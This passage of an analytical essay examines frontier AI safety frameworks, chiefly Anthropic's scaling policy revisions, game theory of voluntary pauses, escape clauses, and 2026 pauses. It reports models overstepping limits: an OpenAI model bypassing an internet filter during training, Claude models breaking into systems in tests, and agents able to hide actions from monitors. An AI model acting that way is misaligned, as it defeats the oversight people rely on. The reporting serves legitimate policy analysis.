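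The two participants in the 2023 conversation disagreed about how much tests could achieve. The more optimistic one thought that if developers scaled up in small steps, testers could probably tell when the risk of an existential catastrophe began to exceed 1 per cent, although a 0.1 per cent risk might be harder to detect. The sceptic replied that once a company must pass a test to continue, the test has to withstand billions of dollars' worth of effort to pass it, and the company may learn to get the right score without making its model any safer.

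The optimist agreed that tests of this second kind were very tricky. In a note added later, the optimist was more pessimistic and doubted that companies would ever commit to specific tests they could not game. Companies might still promise to let an outside body examine all their evidence, including what they knew internally, and publish its own statement of the risk. Such a promise would be harder to cheat, but it would depend on the outside body's judgment rather than on a test score.

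Anthropic's co-founders had run into the same difficulty. One of them said that a model might be clearly dangerous or clearly safe, but that the technology was so new that there was a "big gray area" in between, and that the policy had been much harder and more complicated to put into practice than expected. Another answered that grey areas were impossible to predict, so the company wanted to implement everything early and find out what went wrong while the stakes were still low. One of them also warned against excessive caution, saying that a building whose fire alarm goes off every week is very unsafe because everyone will ignore the alarm when there is a real fire.

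### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide what to do with a model in the grey area. Under the version of its policy then in force, it could keep a model under ASL-2 safeguards only if it could make a convincing case that the model was far enough below every threshold. Anthropic listed four things that the case had to include:

- an account of the most likely and most serious routes to harm
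- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- attempts to bring out its abilities after removing any safety training that might hide them
- a forecast of how much its results might improve before the next full round of tests

If the company couldn't make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It accepted that it might have to do this for a substantial period with models that had not been shown to be close to the threshold.

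The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but it was not sure the same was true of Claude Opus 4. According to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, Kaplan told *Time* magazine that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. He said the company's modelling suggested it might be possible for someone to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu.

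Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards although it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It left open removing them if further tests showed they were unnecessary, and it ruled out the need for ASL-4.

The new safeguards were quite narrow. Separate AI systems read users' requests and the model's answers as they appeared, and blocked a small class of information about weapons. Anthropic wanted to prevent long, step-by-step assistance, not the sharing of isolated facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It admitted that the filters might occasionally block legitimate questions. The company also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Some require two people to authorise access, and others limit how fast data can leave the secure systems. The weights are so large that a thief would have to copy data at an unusual rate, which would give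 Anthropic a chance to notice and block the transfer.

Anthropic began preparing its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards before it needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to implement the standard because its next models seemed increasingly likely to reach the threshold. The safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic did not need to hold the model back. This is the best evidence so far that graduated thresholds can work as intended, because the company acted before anyone had proved that the danger was real.

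But Anthropic gave up fairly little by being cautious. Applying the safeguards cost money and annoyed some customers, but Anthropic could still sell the model. The decision therefore doesn't show what the company would have done if its doubts had meant shelving Opus 4.

Anthropic had also made the standard slightly easier to meet. In a revision that took effect on 14 May, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, defined as staff who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the threats ASL-3 was meant to address did not justify the extra protection. That may well be right, but critics had predicted this kind of change in 2023, when they said that a company would still be adjusting the standard as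 it reached the threshold.

### What happened to the promise to define ASL-4

If Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, the original policy required it to have defined ASL-4 and written the tests for it before training the model. By then it had dropped that promise. The policy had changed in two stages:

| Version | The next level | How Anthropic shows that a model is below a threshold |
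|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic will define ASL-4, with tests for early warning signs, before it trains an ASL-3 model | Tests chosen in advance, with a sixfold margin |
| October 2024 | Anthropic is working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4 | A written case based on whatever tests are best at the time, with no fixed margin |
| March 2025 | Anthropic will reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards | The same |

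The October 2024 version redefined "AI Safety Level" to mean a set of safeguards rather than a class of models. Anthropic stopped choosing tests in advance because the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one, and because a fixed test might miss a new risk or trigger far too early. It dropped the sixfold margin because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

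Anthropic also downgraded the threshold for autonomy, having decided that the level of ability it first had in mind did not require ASL-3 safeguards. A model that passed half of the 2023 autonomy tasks would have needed those safeguards. From October 2024, a model that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours would only have reached a "checkpoint". Anthropic would then run more tests and give an update on its security, which it aimed to have at or near the ASL-3 standard by that point.

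In March 2025 it dropped its promise to write the tests for each level before reaching the level below. It explained that capabilities do not naturally come in groups, so waiting to define a whole level at once would add needless complexity.

When Obsolete asked about the missing definition, an Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article appeared, the company added, correctly, that its current policy defined thresholds for ASL-4. For biological weapons, for instance, the threshold was a model that could bring a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. But Anthropic had not published the warning tests, and it had left the description of the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update.

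Anthropic listed the change and the reason for it in the changelog at the end of the policy, as a reader of Obsolete pointed out. The summary on Anthropic's website mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

Anthropic's reason for abandoning fixed levels is sensible, because a model may become dangerous in biology long before it can do AI research, or the other way round. But the company could still have kept the deadline by promising to write the tests for the next threshold in each field before a model crossed the current one. Instead it dropped the deadline less than two months before releasing the first model the deadline would have covered.

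Companies may have very little time to define thresholds for dangers that still lack them. In May 2025, Anthropic was still assessing cyberattacks and planned to decide later what the threshold and safeguards should be. Fifteen months later, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own framework.

### Whether AI can do the work of AI researchers

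The thresholds for automated AI research are the hardest to measure. The October 2024 policy had a single threshold, which Anthropic split in two in March 2025. A model reaches the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic must then have ASL-3 security and write a case that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level.

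The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, and Anthropic tried to put a number on it. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after the main training were worth a further threefold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

The threshold is two years of such progress in one year, or roughly a thousandfold (35²) increase in effective compute. It is less precise than it looks because Anthropic described the last of the three factors as an informal estimate. If that factor were 2 instead of 3, normal progress would be about 24-fold a year and the threshold would fall to around 550-fold.

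In 2026 readers noticed that Anthropic's reference to doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling the growth in AI's capabilities or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the growth in capabilities. The two could differ greatly, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips to finish their experiments.

At first, Anthropic could rule out both thresholds by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, since such a model surely couldn't replace a researcher. Once a model can do those tasks, the company has to judge whether it could do the whole job. An entry-level researcher has to choose what to try next, notice mistakes and work with colleagues over months, which is hard to reproduce in a test.

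When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it reported that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. In February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold either, but that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The announcement contained no test score that settled the matter. Anthropic did not want to rely on these assessments alone, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

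Anthropic handled the two grey areas differently. When it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would help to make biological weapons, it treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold. When it became difficult to rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, it decided that the model had not crossed the threshold but took an extra precaution. The practical difference may have been small, because the company already had ASL-3 security and the sabotage report addressed some of the same issues as the case AI R&D-4 would have required. But outsiders could not check the decision against a published score, as they could have with a fixed test. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

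### Whether a single cap avoids the problem

These decisions suggest that companies can make thresholds work early by acting whenever they can't rule out a danger, as OpenAI also did with Astra. But the threshold then depends on how much doubt a company's leaders will accept, rather than on a measurement. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final decision. Leaders lose little by admitting they are unsure if the next set of safeguards is ready, but if it isn't, admitting doubt means stopping, which gives them a strong reason to find the evidence reassuring.

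A single cap on training compute avoids this problem while it lasts, because nobody has to prove what a model can or can't do. A cap on capability would not avoid it, because enforcers of a ban on superintelligence, for example, would have to recognise when a model was about to become superintelligent. They would face a grey area as wide as Anthropic's, and a simple measure such as log-perplexity would not remove it.

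The same problem arises in a harder form when somebody proposes to lift a cap on compute. Anthropic's testers had to decide whether an existing model was dangerous. Whoever decides whether to lift a single cap would have to answer that question about much stronger models that nobody has built, and consider every danger at once. If they followed Aguirre's rule, they might never be able to lift the cap.

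False alarms also do more harm under a single cap. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards that Opus 4 may not have needed, some users faced an over-cautious filter. A cap that stays in place because of a mistaken doubt stops every developer. It is therefore reasonable to add a safeguard on weak evidence but to require stronger evidence for a halt. Supporters of a single cap would object that the worst dangers justify a halt even on weak evidence, because a filter is of little use against a model that is deceiving its makers, and by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late to stop.

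The choice between the two designs therefore depends partly on the danger. For biological weapons, testers can measure reasonable proxies for the danger and companies have safeguards that they can switch on early, so thresholds have a clear advantage. For AI that does its own research or conceals its aims, opinion is already replacing tests, and the safeguards for the highest levels are mostly unwritten. A single cap would allow time to write them, but whoever lifted it would still have to rely on judgment.

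## Whether a company will keep its commitment when rivals do not stop

Even a well-defined threshold restrains a company only if the company does what it promised on reaching it. The company makes that promise when stopping is a distant possibility and requires no immediate sacrifice, but by the time it reaches the threshold, it may have a stronger model almost ready to sell and competitors about to release theirs. Voluntary thresholds can work only if companies keep such promises at least some of the time. People who favour a treaty, or limits shared between companies, mostly doubt that a company will do so if its rivals carry on.

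Economists call this difficulty time inconsistency. The plan that is best beforehand is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a government gains by announcing that it will never pay ransoms, because kidnappers then have less reason to take its citizens. But if they take somebody anyway, paying may be the best option. Kidnappers who foresee this will ignore the announcement.

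### Two companies at a threshold

Suppose two companies, A and B, are approaching a threshold at which each has promised to stop until it has better safeguards. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting its profits and the harm it would suffer in a catastrophe. A's number comes first.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| A continues | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

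Before either company reaches the threshold, A's best plan is to promise to stop. The promise attracts careful employees and reassures regulators, and if B makes the same promise and both keep it, each gets 6 instead of 3. At the threshold, A already has the employees and the goodwill, and only the sacrifice of stopping remains. If B stops, A gets 7 by continuing and 6 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 3 by continuing and 1 by stopping. Continuing is better for each company whatever the other does, so both continue and get 3.

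Breaking a promise also harms a company, since employees may resign and officials may stop believing it. Suppose this harm lowers A's payoff by 1.5 points. If B stops, A now gets 5.5 by continuing and 6 by stopping, so it keeps its promise. If B continues, A gets 1.5 by continuing and 1 by stopping, so it still breaks its promise.

A's decision then depends on what it thinks B is doing. If *p* is the probability that B has stopped:

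value of stopping = 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p*

value of continuing = 5.5*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 + 4*p*

Stopping is better only if *p* is more than one half. Without inspections, A may know only that B hasn't released anything lately, which would also be true if B were training in secret. If inspectors can confirm that B has stopped, *p* rises to nearly 1 and A stops as well. Inspections also reduce the gain from cheating, because A can start again as soon as it learns that B has. But they are not enough by themselves. If A faced no penalty for breaking its promise and B could not respond, A would still prefer a payoff of 7 to one of 6, even if it knew that B had stopped.

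All of this assumes that B would rather have both companies stop than neither. B may not, if it doubts the danger or is so far behind that it needs its rivals to stop to catch up. If B gets 5 when both continue and only 4 when both stop, A's promise and the inspectors make no difference, and B will stop only if someone else forces it to. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees China roughly this way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him on an American pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

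### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the two versions in detail.

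| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready in time | Anthropic stops training or deployment | No promise to stop |
| A model could help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least the same safeguards |
| A model could replace a junior AI researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks are acceptable | Threshold removed |
| A model could fit two years of AI progress into one | Stronger safeguards, never clearly defined | Anthropic pursues its own published safety goals, and recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety |
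| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | A recommendation to the industry |

Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had, so the change affected only future models. But its models were already close to one of the thresholds it removed. Anthropic had just struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, and under version 3.0 it no longer had to decide that question. Williams and Freund add that the new version leaves out radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks without explaining why.

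Anthropic still names circumstances in which it would delay a model. It promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. According to Williams and Freund, it will also adopt stronger safeguards if it has a clear lead. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing an Axios report, quotes Anthropic as saying it would hold back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant. In the two-company example, A would stop if B had stopped or was too far behind to take advantage, which are the cases in which A loses least by stopping.

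It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and it can adopt them at a similar cost. This could raise standards across the industry, but only to the level of the best safeguards that a company has already found affordable.

### What it added

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to start unconventional research projects on stopping the best-resourced thieves. Another is to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. The roadmap's goals "are not hard commitments", but Anthropic will report whether it has met them and will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it.

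Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal model that poses significant additional risks. The reports always cover models that Anthropic uses for large-scale autonomous research. In each report, the company explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it proceeds partly because a model adds little to the risks other developers already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund consider these reports a real advance because no other leading company gives a structured explanation for proceeding or covers models it uses only internally.

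The policy requires outside review only for a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and only if Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the published report. Anthropic judges whether both conditions apply. It hoped to start outside reviews much sooner, but did not want to promise this before it had found suitable reviewers. Many of its employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them, which makes it hard to find a reviewer with expertise and no conflict of interest.

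Anthropic had issued four more versions by July 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the statement that the company can't commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations. It also revises the threshold for automated research. A model now crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI is plausibly making capabilities advance twice as fast as they would without much help from it.

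The second condition may not be far off. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. This doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which concerns capabilities in general and uses a different baseline. If it has, version 3.4 requires it to pursue its security projects, keep fuller logs and have an outsider review its risk reports, but does not require it to pause.

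### Whether one company's pause could make the world less safe

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic wrote, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

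In the two-company example, stopping alone is bad for A. Anthropic claims that it can also be bad for everybody else. That is possible, because safety researchers learn more from stronger models, and a company that has fallen behind probably has less influence on its competitors and on governments.

But when a leading company stops, the companies behind it have less reason to hurry. Amodei concedes in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and writes that a company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices without being in the lead, though less strongly. A pause would therefore reduce Anthropic's influence somewhat and might give the world some time, and it isn't obvious which matters more. That surely depends on the length of the pause, since three years might end Anthropic's safety research but a month would hardly do so.

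Any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can also use this argument, and most companies probably believe this about themselves. If they all do, each has a responsible-sounding reason to continue, and the result is the outcome in the bottom right cell of the table.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, published his own defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the day it was released. He had helped METR develop the original idea, and he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been one of its main goals. He had wanted the policies to give companies a reason to work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to help people agree about the risks.

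Karnofsky thinks the old policy partly succeeded on the first of these. Anthropic's models became harder to trick into helping with biological weapons because the policy made this a public goal, and many departments with other priorities had to cooperate to reach it. He is unsure that it was the best use of everyone's time, but thinks it would not have happened otherwise.

The next level, by contrast, did not make staff act with more urgency. People generally understood the policy to require security against state-backed thieves once models reached certain abilities, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff seemed able only to try things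 that were unlikely to succeed and would probably waste resources, or to make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away. Karnofsky concluded that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable.

He also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, at great cost and with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, this is unusually direct evidence from inside a company that a costly rule can bias the measurements it depends on. Whoever decided whether to lift a single cap would face the same pressure.

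Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate, a company that stopped alone would discredit itself rather than alarm governments into acting, as some people hoped. This is because, for a long period, a company can neither show that its model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. More than nine months after turning on its ASL-3 safeguards, and after a well-funded trial with human participants, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had paused instead, it would have looked deluded, and its competitors would have found it easier to raise money and recruit.

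Karnofsky also denies that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, the game in the table, because he believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. In the table, this would mean that B gets more when both continue than when both stop. If he is right, a promise by Anthropic could not have persuaded these companies to stop. It could still have helped to persuade governments, and he admits that regulators might now conclude that companies don't mean what they recommend. But regulators might also conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies, and he thinks both conclusions are mostly true.

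He doesn't rule out a pause by Anthropic alone. He has a private document describing circumstances that might justify one, but has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into a good rule, because so much depends on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence convincing. This is a fair objection to a detailed rule written years in advance, but outsiders can't hold a company to a document they haven't seen.

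### The case against the change

Critics think the promise failed as soon as keeping it looked likely to require a sacrifice. One commenter on Karnofsky's post considered the new version a broken promise, recalling that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Employees had also told the commenter to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. The commenter accepted that the text had always allowed revisions, but said that employees frequently dismissed and insulted people who predicted that Anthropic would revise it.

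Anthropic encouraged the same reading in public, including in 2023, when it drew the British government's attention to its commitment to pause. Karnofsky agrees that the company is responsible for the impression and says he wishes the original policy had not given it so strongly. Williams and Freund think the company failed to correct it. Some people presumably took jobs at Anthropic, or argued against stricter laws, partly because they believed the promise, and they can't easily undo those decisions.

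The commenter had also told people to expect Anthropic to change its requirement for security against state-backed hackers before it had to meet it, because such security had seemed unachievable. Karnofsky writes that he too already thought it was out of reach if very powerful AI came soon, but expected companies to "figure something out" if they got there without regulation. This is hard to reconcile with how firmly some of his future colleagues described the promise to outsiders.

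Strictly speaking, Anthropic never had to choose between stopping and breaking its promise. Karnofsky began arguing for the change in February 2025, a year before version 3.0 was released and three months before Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards. He thinks it was better to revise the policy openly and early than at the last moment, which would have sent competitors a much worse signal. He is probably right about the signal, but a company that sees a burdensome obligation coming and removes it a year or two ahead is still being time-inconsistent.

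Williams and Freund started out with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They saw three choices for Anthropic:

- keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind
- keep the promise but use its exceptions, which would tempt the company to understate how much risk it was adding
- drop the promise and explain why

They preferred the last, because they thought it was already unlikely that Anthropic would really pause. They mainly worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps government action, whereas the company will attract much less attention if it reports that the risk is unacceptable and then justifies the release. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

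Honesty is a good reason to drop a promise that nobody expects to keep, but Anthropic could have replaced it with smaller ones. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending on the Roadmap's goals, and a board vote before the release of any model above a certain capability. Both would be easy enough for the company to keep whatever its rivals did. They also argue that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI. The company has called for restraint across the industry, but he says it has also worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

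### Escape clauses

Each version of Anthropic's promise contained an escape clause, which releases a company from its commitment if a rival doesn't show the same restraint. METR had recommended such a clause in 2023. Its model clause would let a developer continue past its limit if it believed that the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

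| | What releases the company | What it has to do then |
|---|---|---|
| METR's model, 2023 | Unacceptable risk from other developers, with no other remedy left | Admit that its own scaling is unsafe, and work for limits on everyone |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent | Consult governments, and present its case publicly as far as possible |
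| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes one of its thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the American government |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Acknowledge the change publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm |

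Anthropic's clause became much easier to use between 2023 and 2024. The first version required something close to a malicious actor, while the second required only a competitor with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's clause depends on a release, which everyone can see, but outsiders would struggle to check whether a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds. Karnofsky writes that even Anthropic finds it very hard to know how good its competitors' safeguards are and, to some extent, what their unreleased models can do. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, so its clause may change.

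With an escape clause, a company promises to stop only if its rivals do. In the two-company example, A would keep this promise once breaking its word has consequences, so the clause makes the promise more believable. B can also expect A to match its restraint. But the promise no longer protects anyone if B continues, which is when people most wanted A to be careful.

The protection also weakens as the number of rivals grows. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published its first. If each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping equivalent safeguards, independently of the others, the chance of all eleven doing so would be 0.9^11, or about 31 per cent. Not all of them are close enough to the frontier to matter, but if one that is dropped its safeguards, it could release all the others from their commitments. If one company relaxes its safeguards because of a reckless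 rival, and a third then relaxes its own because the first did, standards fall even though both may have kept to the letter of their policies.

Version 3.0 goes further by changing what Anthropic does when it is unsure about its rivals. As Williams and Freund explain, the company used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might often give the same result if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. It usually doesn't, and in that case it can now continue where the old rule required it to stop.

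### OpenAI's September pause

Companies also stopped work several times in 2026 when no rule clearly required it. After Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on them for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI's two-week pause in August was at least partly a response to a threshold, but its pause in September was not.

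On 20 September, an OpenAI model was training on a task to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the model wrote code to query other search engines, but the queries failed. It then found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet.

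OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own systems to look for others. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. A few days later, on 28 September, it halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

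To meet its second condition, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including some that let them move between systems and reach the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports an 11-day pause, counted from the incident. The wider pause was somewhat shorter because OpenAI decided on it after the incident.

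Since resuming training, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without internet access, and it will continue to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate. The pause was therefore a small single cap that left a rule in place when it ended, which avoids one of the main problems with lifting a cap. However, OpenAI still judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several other weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

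OpenAI later wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other companies worked to comparable standards. In the two-company example, this looks like A stopping while B continues, which is never in A's interest. One explanation is that the pause was short, so the company lost much less than the table suggests. Another is that OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it would have wanted to avoid further incidents.

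### Anthropic's delay

The delay to pretraining that Amodei announced on 30 November is harder to explain as self-protection. He said no particular incident or concern caused it. It will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied by January with its progress on security and alignment.

He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. If a company will give up that much without a rule requiring it, Karnofsky may be right that a policy can work through the people who believe in it rather than through binding promises.

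The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than Amodei implied, since research continued during it. Anthropic's shares, which had been on sale for less than two weeks, closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, WPXI reports, although index funds had to buy them at the time. Like OpenAI's pause, the delay shows that a leading company will stop briefly even when others have not agreed to. Both pauses were far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought it might take to achieve security against states.

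Voluntary stops also do little to persuade rivals to join in, because nobody can predict when the next one will come or check that it is real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after Anthropic's earlier pauses that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei has moved some way towards this view and now wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. His proposal is close to the rule Anthropic dropped in February, but it would apply to every developer.

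January will be a harder test of Anthropic's voluntary restraint than November was. If the safety work has gone badly, the company will have to decide whether to keep waiting, though its rivals will already have had six weeks to catch up.

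## Limits shared between companies and raised in steps

When a company pauses, its rivals can catch up only if they keep going. In June 2026, four months after dropping its promise to stop alone, Anthropic announced that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could speed up progress sharply and make it harder for people to stay in control. According to GSMinfo's *Anthropic закликає пригальмувати гонку ШІ, але лише за умови глобальної домовленості*, the company wanted international coordination, transparent rules and a way to verify compliance. It admitted that training runs are easier to hide than nuclear facilities and some developers would be strongly tempted to continue in secret.

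Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The pledge could still help if rivals believed it. In the earlier two-company example, B gets 6 by stopping if A then stops too, and only 3 if both continue, so a credible promise from A gives B a reason to go first. With half a dozen companies, though, one refusal releases all the others. Even willing companies can't act on such a promise until they agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Between September and December 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed partial answers.

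### Pachocki's measure

In the essay on perplexity that OpenAI published on 22 November, Jakub Pachocki proposed that the leading developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He hopes the agreement would lead to a common framework for setting further limits.

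He chose perplexity because he thinks pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, creates most of a model's intelligence, while prompting and reinforcement learning mainly bring out abilities that are already there. Perplexity has also remained useful for longer than other tests. Most of today's benchmarks would make little sense for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had already more or less mastered those that researchers used for GPT-2. A perplexity limit would also account for better algorithms, which a compute limit misses. For this reason, one METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, thought perplexity much better than compute alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

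For a small example of the calculation, suppose a test text has only four tokens (words or parts of words), and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4. Using natural logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.4) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.805

perplexity = e^0.805 ≈ 2.24

On average, the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.24 equally likely options. If a better model raised the third probability from 0.25 to 0.5, log-perplexity would fall to about 0.63.

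OpenAI's published values look like this, if they too use natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A model from 2026 | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

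In the next window, the model's uncertainty would be about that of a coin toss. Nothing special has to happen at that point, and Pachocki expects new abilities there only because earlier drops in uncertainty of this size brought them.

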